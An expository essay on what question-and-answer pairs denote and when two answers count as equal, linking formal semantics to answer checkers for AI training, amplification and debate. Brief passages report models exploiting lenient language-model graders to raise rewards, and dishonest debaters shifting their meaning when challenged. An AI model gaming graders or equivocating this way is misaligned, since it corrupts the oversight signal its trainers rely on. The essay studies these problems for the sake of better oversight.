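# What a question and answer pair denotes, and when two answers are equally good

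## Why would anyone need to say when two answers are equally good?

An answer takes part of its meaning from its question. "Yes" after "Is the door locked?" tells the asker something different from "yes" after "Has anyone called Ana?" Linguists and philosophers of language therefore study the question and answer as a pair. The pair's denotation is what the two express together, and theorists usually model it as the set of possible situations in which the answer is right. One can then ask whether two answers to the same question mean the same thing. Teachers make this comparison whenever they mark an exam. People who train AI systems make it too, but they must write it down as a procedure because they have far more answers to compare than anyone could check by hand.

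Take a team of three people, Ana, Ben and Chen. Someone asks "Who can open the server room?" and four colleagues reply:

- "Ana and Ben"
- "Everyone but Chen"
- "Ana"
- "The people with keys"

Suppose that Ana and Ben hold the only keys, so they can open the door and Chen cannot. Then nobody has said anything false, at least if the colleague who said "Ana" meant to name one suitable person rather than everyone who can open the door.

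Whether two answers are equally good is a separate question from whether they are the same, because it depends on who is asking. Someone who left a laptop in the room needs only one person with access, so "Ana" is as good an answer as "Ana and Ben", provided Ana is in the building. For a security auditor, "Ana" is a bad answer because it leaves out Ben. Answers that seem the same can also differ in how good they are. "Ana and Ben" and "Everyone but Chen" look like the same answer, since one colleague names the people on the list and the other names the person off it. A member of the team would call them one answer in two wordings, but a visitor who has never met the team can act on the first and not the second.

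### The server room in eight worlds

A *possible world* is one complete way things could be. All that matters here is whether each of three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, can open the door, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds to consider. A *proposition*, which is what a sentence expresses, is the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. "Ana can open the door" is true in four of the eight. "Ana and Ben can open the door" is true in two, because it leaves open whether Chen can. "Ana and Ben can open the door, and nobody else can" is true in one.

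People who reply "Ana and Ben" to a question with "who" usually mean the list to be complete. An *exhaustive* answer settles the question completely, including who is not on the list. Understood this way, "Ana and Ben" and "Everyone but Chen" leave the same single world possible, so they express the same proposition. A colleague who says "Ana" only to name somebody suitable gives a *mention-some* answer, which leaves four worlds possible.

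The eight worlds cannot represent the reply "The people with keys", because they don't specify who holds a key. If each person may also hold a key or not, there are 8 × 8 = 64 worlds. The reply leaves only the eight in which the people who can open the door are exactly the people who hold keys. "Ana and Ben", read as a complete list, also leaves eight, in which only those two can open the door and anyone may hold a key. The two sets share only one world, in which Ana and Ben are the only people who can open the door and the only people who hold keys. That happens to be the actual world, which is why the replies look so alike to anyone who knows the team.

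Logicians call what an expression picks out in a given world its *extension*. In the actual world, "the people with keys" and "Ana and Ben" both pick out Ana and Ben, so they have the same extension. If Ben lent his key to Chen, "the people with keys" would pick out Ana and Chen, while "Ana and Ben" would still pick out Ana and Ben. The two replies therefore count as the same answer if we compare only their extensions in the actual world, but not if we compare the propositions they express. The reply about keys rules out none of the original eight possibilities for an asker who has no idea who holds keys, but it leaves only one for an asker who can consult the key register.

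This also complicates the case of the visitor. A visitor who does not know who is on the team has to consider more worlds, including some with other teams, and across those worlds "Ana and Ben" and "Everyone but Chen" express different propositions. Whether two answers express the same proposition always depends on which worlds are considered, and in practice somebody has to choose them.

Having the same proposition is an *equivalence relation*. It is reflexive (each answer matches itself), symmetric (if "Ana and Ben" matches "Everyone but Chen", the reverse also holds) and transitive (if one answer matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third). Any such relation sorts things into classes that don't overlap. On Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1984 account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* entry, a question sorts worlds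 in this way too, with two worlds in the same class when its true exhaustive answer is the same in both. "Who can open the server room?" divides the 64 worlds into eight classes of eight, while "Can Chen open it?" divides them into two classes of 32.

It is much less clear that being equally good is an equivalence relation. Suppose the question is how many minutes it takes to fetch a key, and an error of one minute does not matter. Then 10 is as good as 11 and 11 is as good as 12, but 10 is not as good as 12. Theorists of questions met a version of this problem when they tried to model which differences between worlds people in a conversation care about. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, people may want to tell world *w* from world *v* but not care about telling either from a third world *u*. The problem affects grading when an accepted answer becomes the standard for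 the next one, but a grader who compares every answer with one fixed answer will never notice it.

Theorists also disagree about what counts as an answer. The encyclopedia's example is "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists count the full sentence "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" as the correct answer and do not count the bare name as an answer. Pavel Tichý held the opposite. David Braun would accept both that sentence and "Someone over three inches tall was the President of the USA in 1978" as correct answers. On Braun's view, a correct answer can be worthless to the person who asked, so we cannot define a good answer as a correct one.

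### Where the supervision of AI depends on the comparison

An *oversight scheme* is a procedure by which people, often with AI help, judge or train an AI system whose work they cannot fully check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as supervision that stays reliable after AI systems reach broadly human-level performance. In their experiment, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chat assistant. Multiple-choice answers are easy to score because two answers are the same when their letters match, but most questions people ask an AI system are not multiple-choice.

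The simplest method is to compare the model's answer with a *reference answer*, which the trainers take to be correct. A program extracts the final answer from the model's response, puts it into a standard form and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on such programs, lists the usual tests: rules for matching strings of characters, numerical tolerances and symbolic comparison of formulas. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, the result of the test is the reward. If the reference is "Ana and Ben" and the model writes "Everyone but Chen", the strings don't match and the model gets no reward, even if both answers name the same people.

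That is a false negative, which happens when a test is too strict. *TinyV* (2025) traces most such errors in mathematics to natural language in the response or the reference. When valid answers are marked wrong, the model loses a signal it should have learned from, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). A test that is too lenient makes false positives. It might pass "Ana" because the name appears in the reference, and a model trained against that test would get no extra reward for mentioning Ben. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found this kind of problem in practice when it compared rule-based checkers with language models acting as graders. The language models were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but easier to exploit when another model was trained against them, and rewards rose without a matching gain in real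 performance.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that its results do not show leniency to be the worse fault. In its programming experiments, a grader could accept most of the correct programs and still give poor training rewards, but the comparison did not separate the effects of the two kinds of error. Trainers also cannot avoid the problem by using only questions with easily checked answers, since *TinyV* reports that models trained on such questions did poorly on questions whose answers are hard to check.

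*Amplification* trains a model without an answer key. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks too large for one person to perform or judge. A person breaks a question into smaller ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines their answers into a final one. The model then trains on the original question and the final answer. At the start the model answers at random and the person does all the work. Once it can handle simple questions, the person can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and these become the next training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the plainest version imitative amplification, in which the model learns to imitate the person who has the model's help.

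Training here compares the model's answer with the person's. Christiano and colleagues say explicitly that they have no external measure of a "good" answer. The only standard is how the person combines the smaller answers. Their model learned to predict the target symbol by symbol, which is a very strict comparison. If the person wrote "Ana and Ben", a model that would have answered "Everyone but Chen" is trained away from a good answer just to match the person's phrasing. A looser comparison might accept "Ana". In the next round, a person who wants to know how many people have access asks the model who can open the door, hears "Ana", and writes down "one". That false total is now training data. Amplification uses the model's answers to build later ones, so an omission that did no harm to the person with the laptop can cause an error in a later answer.

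The 2018 experiments could not show either effect. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Each question had one correct value. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the true answers, which is evidence that the loop can be stable, but we can infer little from this about freely worded answers.

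*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge, ultimately a human, picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead of objecting, she should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

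The rules allow both sides to give the same answer, so the judge has to recognize when they have. Suppose Alice says "Ana and Ben" and Bob says "Everyone but Chen", which here name the same people. A judge who is too strict treats these as rival answers and has to pick a winner on style alone. The same judge might punish Alice for switching answers when she has only rephrased hers. A judge who is too lenient treats "Ana" and "Ana and Ben" as the same answer, so Alice and Bob never have the argument that would have revealed Ben's access.

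Irving and colleagues tested a version of debate without language. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit and between them revealed six of its pixels to a judge, a program that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. One player was honest and the other lied. The honest player won 88.9% of the games when the liar had to name one false digit in advance, but only 74.4% when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Holding a debater to one definite answer makes lying a good deal harder, at least in this game, where a 5 and an 8 can never be two wordings of the same answer. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also keeps the two answers distinct, by randomly assigning opposing answers to two copies of a model, which works only if someone already has a pair of answers known to conflict.

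A debater who answers in ordinary sentences can change the answer without changing the words. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates at the AI company OpenAI in 2019 and report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters did this when challenged, each time claiming to have meant whatever was convenient. For example, "There are two primes between 5 and 10" is true if the range includes 5 and false if it does not. A judge who compares only the wording will treat the two readings as one answer and cannot hold the debater to either.

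## What does a question and answer pair denote?

We have to interpret an answer together with its question to find out which proposition it expresses. A "yes" by itself is neither true nor false. After "Can Ana open the server room?" it is true in the four worlds where Ana can, and after "Can Chen open the server room?" it is true in the four where Chen can. Only two worlds belong to both sets. Likewise, the name "Ana" expresses nothing true or false until somebody has asked a question such as "Who can open the server room?" or "Who has gone home?"

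According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the linguist Manfred Krifka combines question and answer by treating the question as a function together with a list of the things it can apply to. For "Who on the team can open the server room?" the list is Ana, Ben and Chen, and the function takes each person to the proposition that this person can open the room. The answer "Ana" therefore gives the proposition that Ana can open it. For a yes-or-no question, the list contains two operations on propositions. "Yes" leaves the proposition in the question as it is, and "no" replaces it with its complement, the set of worlds where that proposition is false. So "yes" has a constant meaning, but that meaning is an operation, which yields a proposition only when there is a question to supply one.

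The question affects how people interpret even a full sentence such as "Ana can open the server room." As a reply to "Can Ana open it?", the sentence leaves open whether anybody else can, but as a reply to "Who can open it?", it would lead many listeners to conclude that Ben and Chen cannot. Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) argue more generally, in *Studies on the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, that people who never asked anything would have no need of assertions, and that we can understand questions and assertions only together.

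### The definition, applied to the server room

Let W be the set of worlds under consideration, Q a question, and a an answer to it. The *denotation* of the pair (Q, a) is the set of worlds in W in which a, read as a reply to Q, is true. Two answers a and b to Q are *denotationally equal* when (Q, a) and (Q, b) have the same denotation, meaning that a and b are true in exactly the same worlds in W when read as replies to Q.

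In the server room example, each world's label gives the initials of the people who can open the door. AB is the world where Ana and Ben can open it but Chen cannot, and 0 is the world where nobody can.

| Question | Answer | Denotation of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Can Ana open it? | "Yes" | ABC, AB, AC, A |
| Can Chen open it? | "Yes" | ABC, AC, BC, C |
| Can Chen open it? | "No" | AB, A, B, 0 |
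| Who can open it? | "Ana can" (others may too) | ABC, AB, AC, A |
| Who can open it? | "Ana and Ben can" (Chen may too) | ABC, AB |
| Who can open it? | "Ana and Ben" (the complete list) | AB |
| Who can open it? | "Everyone but Chen" | AB |

The answers "Ana and Ben" and "Everyone but Chen" are therefore denotationally equal if the colleague who said "Ana and Ben" meant it as a complete list, and unequal otherwise. The words "Ana and Ben" are compatible with both readings.

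An answer is more informative when its set of worlds is smaller. The complete list entails "Ana and Ben can", which entails "Ana can", because each answer's set of worlds lies inside the next. Entailment in one direction does not make two answers equal, so a test that only checked whether the reference answer entails the model's answer would accept the incomplete answer "Ana".

Denotational equality also ignores wording altogether. Shan and ten Cate, in *The Partition Semantics of Questions, Syntactically*, illustrate how far this goes with three replies to "Is John friendly?":

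- "John is friendly"
- "John is not unfriendly"
- "If 2+2=4 then John is friendly, otherwise it is raining"

All three are true in exactly the same worlds, so anyone who models propositions as sets of worlds must count them as one answer. In 1981, the linguists James Higginbotham and Robert May instead distinguished questions by their linguistic form. For them, asking for the sum of 16 and 2 is a different question from asking for 3 times 6, which seems right. But Shan and ten Cate point out that a theory of this kind also leaves "not unfriendly" unrelated to "friendly", which seems wrong. They suggest that some relation of intermediate strictness could replace logical equivalence without changing the rest of the theory, though they don't say which. They also mention the option of accepting the third reply as an answer and attributing its oddness to bad manners in conversation.

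Whether two answers are equally good also depends on what the speakers already take for granted. If both know that Sue is John's mother, "Sue left" answers "Did John's mother leave?" as well as "yes" does. Their shared knowledge removes from W every world in which Sue is not John's mother, and the two replies are denotationally equal over the remaining worlds.

### Three theories of what a question denotes

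The definition relies on the phrase "read as a reply to Q". Theories of questions are attempts to explain what Q contributes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the three classic ones.

Charles Hamblin (1973) held that a question sets up a choice between propositions, which are its possible answers. On his theory "Who can open the server room?" denotes a set of three propositions: that Ana can, that Ben can, and that Chen can. The set is the same in every world. Lauri Karttunen (1977) kept only the true answers, so the question denotes the propositions that Ana can and that Ben can in world AB, and only the proposition that Ana can in world A. The difference is inessential, as Karttunen acknowledged, because anyone who has the full set of possible answers can work out which of them are true in a given world.

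Both theories leave unclear what counts as a possible answer. The encyclopedia lists four replies to "Who is coming for dinner tonight?": "Paul is coming", "Only Paul and Nina are coming", "Some girls from my class are coming" and "I don't know". Hamblin and Karttunen count only the first as an answer, but neither gives a criterion that excludes the other three. This makes comparing answers awkward, because the second reply is the most informative of the four.

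For Groenendijk and Stokhof, a question instead denotes a single proposition in each world, its true exhaustive answer there. Worlds with the same true exhaustive answer form a *cell*, and the division of W into these non-overlapping cells is a *partition*. As Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) explain in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, a chapter of the same dissertation, a question with "who" has as many cells as its predicate has possible extensions. With three people, "can open the server room" has eight possible extensions, so "Who can open the server room?" has eight cells.

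We can also build the same eight cells from yes-or-no questions. "Can Ana open it?" divides the worlds into two sets, and so do the questions about Ben and Chen. Combining these three divisions gives the partition for "Who can open it?", so every complete answer to that question also answers the three yes-or-no questions. For example, someone who learns that exactly Ana and Ben can open the door also learns that the answer to "Can Chen open it?" is "no".

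The theories come apart over what it takes to know the answer. Suppose that a guard in world AB believes that all three members of the team can open the door. The guard is right about Ana and Ben and wrong about Chen. If knowing who can open the door means knowing every proposition in Karttunen's set, the guard knows it, because the set contains nothing about Chen. Groenendijk and Stokhof disagree, since their single proposition includes the fact that Chen cannot. They supported this with an inference that most people find valid: John believes that Bill and Suzy walk, only Bill walks, so John does not know who walks. The guard's case has the same form, and it is a good reason to think that at least some questions call for an exhaustive answer. (A person who only needs to be let in would be content with less.)

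#### Two uses of "denotation"

The word "denotation" has two uses in this literature. Aloni (2013), in *Questions, identity and knowledge*, follows Groenendijk and Stokhof in calling the true exhaustive answer in a world the question's denotation in that world. The denotation of "Who can open the server room?" therefore changes with the facts. It is the set containing only AB if AB is the actual world, and the set containing only C if C is. A question and answer pair, however, has the same denotation whatever the facts are. Paired with this question, "Ana and Ben", meant as a complete list, denotes the set containing only AB even if C is the actual world and the answer is therefore false. The pair's denotation is the same as the question's denotation in the actual world exactly when the answer is both true and complete.

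The shifting kind of denotation is also useful for describing what someone else knows. Aloni points out that a speaker who doesn't know whether it is raining can still say that John knows whether it is raining. The speaker attributes to John knowledge of whichever proposition the question denotes, without knowing which one.

Even the word "question" is ambiguous. Groenendijk and Stokhof warn that they use the word for interrogative sentences in two of the earlier papers in their dissertation, and for the content of those sentences in later ones.

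#### What a partition leaves out

The partition does not determine what "yes" means. "Is the door locked?" and "Is the door unlocked?" divide the worlds into the same two cells, so Groenendijk and Stokhof treat a question and its negated counterpart as equivalent. But "yes" to one means "no" to the other. In a related example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Is the door open?" and "Is the door open or closed?" have the same complete answers, but "yes" is not a sensible answer to the second. We therefore need a richer form of the question, such as Krifka's function and list, to get from a short answer to a set of worlds. We can then use the partition to work out how much of the question that set settles.

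*Idle Questions* (Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, 2024) states the usual rule that a complete answer is a single cell and a partial answer is two or more cells taken together. "Ana can" is a partial answer made up of four cells. Under this rule, the colleague's reply "The people with keys" is not even a partial answer to "Who can open the server room?", although the pair still has a denotation. In the 64-world version, which also records who holds a key, the reply is true in just one of the eight worlds in each cell, so it rules out no cell and doesn't contain all of any cell.

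Shan and ten Cate describe the same boundary in terms of grammar. They prove that a sentence of first-order logic answers a question, in the partition theory's sense, exactly when it is equivalent to one built from instances of the question (such as "Ana can open it") and identity statements, using "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". Any names in those instances and statements must be *rigid*, meaning that they pick out the same thing in every world under consideration. "Ana can and Chen can't" is therefore an answer, but "The people with keys can" is not, because the description picks out different people in different worlds. Given this result, a program could look for answers by manipulating symbols, without going through the worlds one by one.

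Groenendijk and Stokhof accept that "The people with keys" can be a useful reply. They represent what the asker knows as a set of worlds and count a reply as an answer for that asker if, once the asker accepts it, all the remaining worlds lie in one cell. For an asker who has read the key register, "The people with keys" and "Ana and Ben" leave the same single world. Groenendijk and Stokhof call such names and descriptions pragmatically equivalent and conclude that we must know the asker's information to tell whether two logically unrelated propositions serve equally well.

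Some questions don't divide the worlds into cells. One example is "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?" The natural answers are "If Ann comes, Bill will" and "If Ann comes, Bill won't". On the standard logical reading of "if", both are true in every world where Ann doesn't come, so they overlap, and cells cannot overlap. One can force a partition by making "Ann and Bill are both coming" the complete answer, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says, the only reason for this choice is that the theory requires it.

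Recording, for each pair of worlds, whether the asker cares about the difference would not repair the theory. An abstract example from the encyclopedia, applied here to the server room, shows why. Suppose everybody knows that exactly one member of the team cannot open the door, which leaves the worlds AB, AC and BC. The asker wants the name of any one person who can. Ana can open the door in both AB and AC, Ben in both AB and BC, and Chen in both AC and BC, so the asker never needs to tell any two of the worlds apart. But while all three are still possible, no one name is sure to be correct. A list of pairs cannot express what the asker wants to know, because that depends on all three worlds together.

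*Inquisitive semantics*, a more recent theory by Groenendijk, Ivano Ciardelli, Floris Roelofsen and others, avoids the difficulty by treating a question as the set of all propositions that would settle it. Any proposition more informative than one in the set also settles the question, so the set must contain it too. Every partition corresponds to a set of this kind, but many such sets don't correspond to any partition. In the three-world example, "Ana can", "Ben can" and "Chen can" each settle the question, although any two of them overlap. The theories disagree about which denotations settle which questions, but they give a pair the same denotation, since "Ana can" is true in the same worlds under each theory.

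### Should the question stay in the content?

So far, we have used the question to find a set of worlds and could then discard it. Several philosophers think we should keep it, partly because different questions can have the same true answer. In world AB, the true complete answer to both "Who can open the server room?" and "Is it exactly Ana and Ben who can open the server room?" is that exactly Ana and Ben can. In world C, the answer to the first question is that only Chen can, while the answer to the second is "no", which leaves seven worlds possible.

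Schaffer (2007), in *Knowing the Answer*, calls questions with the same true answer *convergent* and uses them against the widely held view that to know who, where or whether is just to know the proposition that answers the question. Suppose that George W. Bush is on television. "Is Bush or Janet Jackson on television?" and "Is Bush or Will Ferrell on television?" then have the same true answer, so on this view anybody who knows the answer to one knows the answer to the other. But almost anyone can tell Bush from Jackson, a pop singer, while Ferrell is a comedian who does a passable impression of Bush, so someone may be able to answer the first question but not the second. Schaffer concludes that knowledge relates a person, a proposition and a question. A person can know that Bush is on television *as the answer to* one question without knowing it as the answer to another. Schaffer notes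 that changing the wrong options on a multiple-choice exam can likewise turn an easy question into a hard one.

A defender of the standard view could reply that "I know whether it is Bush or Ferrell" suggests, but does not strictly mean, that the speaker has evidence against Ferrell. Schaffer answers that speakers can take back a mere suggestion, but they can't do so here, since it sounds absurd to add "and I have no evidence against the possibility that it is Ferrell". He also finds the pattern with other verbs, such as "forget". Someone who left the keys on the table may have forgotten whether they are on the table or by the phone, but not whether they are on the table or in the fridge, because that person remembers that the keys are not in the fridge.

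*Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) formalizes a similar proposal about belief. A question Q is a partition, an answer A is a set of its cells, and the content of a belief is the ordered pair ⟨Q, A⟩. The pair is true in a world if that world is in one of the cells in A. The worlds where it is true are what this section calls the pair's denotation, but the ordered pair also includes the question. For example, "Yes" to "Can Ana open it?" and "Ana can" to "Who can open it?" are both true in ABC, AB, AC and A, but they give different ordered pairs because the first question has two cells and the second has eight.

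Hoek argues for the distinction by noting that people act on information in one situation and fail to act on the same information in another. In one of his stories, a sphinx promises Tom riches if he can name an English word that ends in "-mt". Tom gives up. That night he writes home that he never dreamt sphinxes were real, and spells "dreamt" correctly. If Tom believed all along that "dreamt" ends in "-mt", he should have been able to answer the sphinx, and if he didn't, it is hard to explain his spelling. Hoek's solution is that Tom had an answer to "How do you spell *dreamt*?" but none to "Which English words end in *-mt*?", even though the belief he had is true in the same worlds as the one he lacked.

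To turn this into a theory of action, Hoek needs to say when a person faces a question, and on his account the choice they are making determines this. For someone deciding which wine to bring to a dinner party, worlds differ in value only according to whether the host serves chicken, beef or herring, so the choice raises the question of what is for dinner. A belief that answers this question guides choices that raise it, but need not affect choices that raise other questions. For example, a guest who believes that dinner will be beef won't bring white wine if red would be better in every world with beef.

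Other philosophers explain Tom's failure by saying that people only sometimes act on their beliefs. Hoek objects that when we see someone calmly drinking tea, we infer that they don't believe it is poisoned, and we could not infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs.

Hoek's chapter *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* adds a logical argument against using sets of worlds alone. Suppose that anyone who believes "p and q" also believes q, which seems a very easy inference. Let q be any consequence of p. Then p and "p and q" are true in the same worlds, so if contents are just sets of worlds, anyone who believes p also believes "p and q", and therefore q. Everybody would believe every consequence of each of their beliefs. A man who believes that a box holds exactly 13 cartons of a dozen eggs would have to believe that it holds 156 eggs, even if he hadn't done the multiplication.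 Hoek blocks the argument by limiting the consequences a person must believe to those that answer part of the question they began with. Someone who believes that it is 8:30 pm must also believe that it is evening, because "Is it evening?" is part of "What time is it?"

#### Objections

Kipper and colleagues argue that this rule still requires people to believe too much. Their example is Chip, who knows by heart that his debit card's security code is 107. Every complete answer to "What is the code?" determines an answer to "Is the code prime?", since each number is either prime or not. The second question is therefore part of the first, so on Hoek's theory Chip must believe that his code is prime. He must also believe that it is the 28th prime, along with every other mathematical fact about 107.

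They find a second problem in one of Hoek's own cases. Juliet comes home to a note about an upset caller. The phone number on it is smudged and she can read only the last digits, 6300, but she recognises the number as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she dials 212-529 and cannot remember the rest. Hoek says she can answer the question the note raises but not the one she faces in the booth. But he also lets believers combine an answer to a question with an answer to one of its parts. "Does Romeo's number end in 6300?" is part of "What is Romeo's number?" Juliet believes "yes" to the part, and in the booth she seems to have a partial answer to the whole, that the number begins with 212-529. Together, these beliefs give her the entire number, so she should be able to dial it.

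Both objections are strong, but they apply to Hoek's rules for getting from one belief to another, not to the idea that a content includes a question. Kipper and colleagues themselves end by sketching a more general version of his account.

A different objection is that we can explain such cases without putting the question into the content. Aloni describes two face-down cards, the Ace of Hearts, which wins ten dollars, and the Ace of Spades, which loses ten. You know which card wins if someone is asking about the rules, but not if they want to pick it up, because you can't tell whether the Ace of Hearts is the card on the left. On Aloni's account, the context selects a way of identifying the cards, by suit or by position. Each way gives the question a different true answer, and you know only one of them. The proposition you know is an ordinary set of worlds. Citing work with Paul Égré and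 others, she adds that the partition theory can also handle Schaffer's convergent questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aloni and Égré trace that problem to a pragmatic ambiguity in what it means to know an answer.

Lawrence (2017), in *Nominalization, Specification, and Investigation*, suggests that a speaker can indicate which question they are answering without making that question part of what they assert. "Jupiter has four moons" and "The number of Jupiter's moons is four" seem to be true in the same circumstances, which is puzzling if only the second is about a number. Lawrence analyses the second as a miniature dialogue: "How many moons does Jupiter have? Four." A speaker who utters it asserts only the answer, but also marks it as a reply to a "how many" question.

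The dispute makes no difference when we compare two answers to the same question. Hoek's ordered pairs ⟨Q, A⟩ and ⟨Q, B⟩ are identical exactly when A and B are the same set of cells, and because cells never overlap, this happens exactly when the two answers are true in the same worlds. For example, "107" and "the 28th prime" are both complete answers to "What is the code?" and pick out the same cell, so Hoek's theory counts them as the same answer, as the plain definition does. Keeping the question matters when somebody carries an answer over from one question to another, as when an examiner credits a student with telling Bush from Ferrell because the student could tell Bush from Jackson.

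## Is having the same denotation the right standard?

Two answers have different denotations if one is true and the other false in even a single possible world, however remote that world is and however little the asker cares about it. A grader who used this standard would reject many answers that any teacher would accept. The grader would also wrongly accept some uninformative answers to mathematical questions, because an answer that tells the asker nothing can be true in exactly the same worlds as one that is informative.

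### Why careful writers rarely match

Suppose someone asks how tall the server rack is. One colleague writes "2 metres" and another writes "198 centimetres". If both figures are exact, they contradict each other. If the colleagues were rounding to the nearest metre and the nearest centimetre, "2 metres" is true of any height from 1.5 to 2.5 metres, and "198 centimetres" only of heights from 197.5 to 198.5 centimetres. The denotations differ either way, but for most purposes the two answers count as the same. Graders can't ignore all small differences, though, because in pure mathematics a small difference may make an answer wrong. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that existing checkers may accept 0.99999997 when the correct answer is 1.

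Vague words, unlike rounded numbers, have no definite limits. If one colleague says that Ben gets in "around nine" and another says "nine-ish", they seem to agree completely. But neither phrase settles whether an arrival at 9:20 counts, so there are no definite sets of worlds to compare. We could choose a cut-off for each phrase, but any choice would be arbitrary, and the two answers would count as equal only if we happened to choose the same cut-off for both.

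Extra detail also changes an answer's denotation. "Ana and Ben, who got their keys in March" is false in every world where they got their keys in April, so it has a smaller denotation than "Ana and Ben". If they did get their keys in April, the longer answer is false as a whole, even though both names are right.

Some differences between answers come from ambiguity in the question. In "Who can open the server room?", "can" may mean having the means or having permission. One colleague writes "Ana and Ben" because they hold the keys, and another writes "Only Ana" because company rules allow only her to go in. The answers express different propositions, and each is true as its writer meant it. If we apply the same reading to both, one of them is false.

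Writers who understand every word the same way may still make different assumptions. If one answers "Ana and Ben" and another answers "Ana, Ben and the caretaker", the first may have assumed that the question was only about the team, while the second counted everybody in the building. Because neither wrote the assumption down, a grader who has only the two answers will think they disagree about the caretaker when they may not.

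Longer answers give such differences more chances to arise. Suppose a full answer covers ten details, and two careful writers agree on each detail with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that they agree on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Under a standard of exact equality, their answers would count as different about 65% of the time, although on average they agree on nine details out of ten. With twenty details, their answers would match only about 12% of the time. For ten-detail answers to match 90% of the time, the writers would have to agree on each detail about 99% of the time.

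These figures assume that the disagreements are independent. If they tend to occur together, for example because one writer sometimes relies on an outdated manual, full matches become more common, up to a maximum of 90%. At the other extreme, every pair of answers could differ in exactly one detail, and then no pair would match fully.

### How people group answers

Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Answer Consolidation*, collected human judgements about which answers are the same. They wanted systems that use the web to answer questions to show users each distinct answer only once. To build their dataset, QUASI, they took 5,000 questions from Quora. For each question, they retrieved ten relevant sentences from the web and added an unrelated one to catch inattentive workers. Three paid workers then removed the sentences that did not answer the question and grouped the rest by answer.

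Zhou and colleagues define sameness by turning each answer into a yes-or-no question and checking whether the other answer implies a "yes". In their example, the original question is whether coffee is good for your health. The answer "Coffee can make you slim down" becomes "Can coffee make you slim down?", and the answer "Coffee can help with weight loss" implies a "yes". The first answer also implies a "yes" to "Can coffee help with weight loss?", so the two are equivalent. "Coffee can relieve headache" is irrelevant to both questions, so it is a different answer.

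Two replies of "yes" mean that each answer entails the other, so on a strict reading this is a test of denotational equality. (As written, the rule also seems to match answers that contradict each other, such as "Coffee is healthy" and "Coffee is unhealthy", because each implies a "no" to the other's question. Presumably the workers didn't group sentences that way.)

The workers often disagreed, even though Zhou and colleagues had admitted only the quarter or so who passed a qualifying test. Their average rate of agreement on whether two sentences belonged together was 84.8%. But most pairs don't belong together, so workers would often agree by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was only 0.46. Zhou and colleagues then discarded every sentence whose grouping was in dispute, which left 24,006 of the 37,588 sentences that all three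 workers had put into some group. The final dataset, QUASI, has 4,699 questions and 19,676 groups, or about four groups per question and 1.22 sentences per group. It therefore contains the clear cases, and a random sample of answers would be harder to sort.

To see what makes two answers the same in people's eyes, Zhou and colleagues examined 100 pairs of sentences from the same group.

| What differs | Share of pairs | Example |
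|---|---|---|
| Only capitals, punctuation or short forms | 9% | "scientists think" and "Scientists think" |
| The sentences, but not the words that give the answer | 47% | Two sentences that name *Hamlet* as a story of revenge |
| Articles, tenses or synonyms in the answer | 11% | Getting a job is "very challenging" or "an overwhelming challenge" |
| The phrasing of the whole answer | 30% | Breathing brings in "good air", or it brings in oxygen |
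| Doubtful pairs, where the researchers disagreed with the workers | 3% | Two different comparisons of the gods Zeus and Odin |

Once a program had picked out the answer in each sentence, it could match the first two kinds, 56% of the pairs, by comparing strings of characters. A dictionary of synonyms would help with the 11% that show lexical variation. Matching the 30% with semantic variation requires understanding both answers, and sometimes knowing facts that neither mentions. With only 100 pairs, the true share of semantic variation could be ten points higher or lower.

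Some pairs that people grouped together have different denotations. In the breathing example, one sentence describes "getting the good air in and the bad air out", and the other says that the body takes in oxygen and gets rid of carbon dioxide and water. In a world where the lungs released no water, only the first could be true. In another pair, one sentence recommends *Casablanca* and the other recommends the Humphrey Bogart and Ingrid Bergman film about love and loss in the Second World War. Both refer to the same film in the actual world, but they would not in a world where the studio cast other actors.

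Zhou and colleagues also looked at pairs that the workers had grouped and one of their own models had separated. In 7 of the 42 unambiguous cases, one answer entailed the other but not the reverse. One-way entailment doesn't satisfy the yes-or-no rule, but the workers grouped these answers anyway, and Zhou and colleagues agree that they are redundant. We can't tell from this how often people treat unequal answers as the same, because the sample includes only pairs on which a model disagreed with the workers. But even people working with an explicit definition of equivalence sometimes relax it.

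Workers had a different problem with 2.6% of the sentences, which they marked as hard to put into any group. For example, one source's answer to what to see in San Diego lists the zoo, Balboa Park and SeaWorld. This overlaps with every answer that recommends one of the three, but it is not the same as any of them. An equivalence relation sorts answers into classes that don't overlap, so it can't represent partial agreement.

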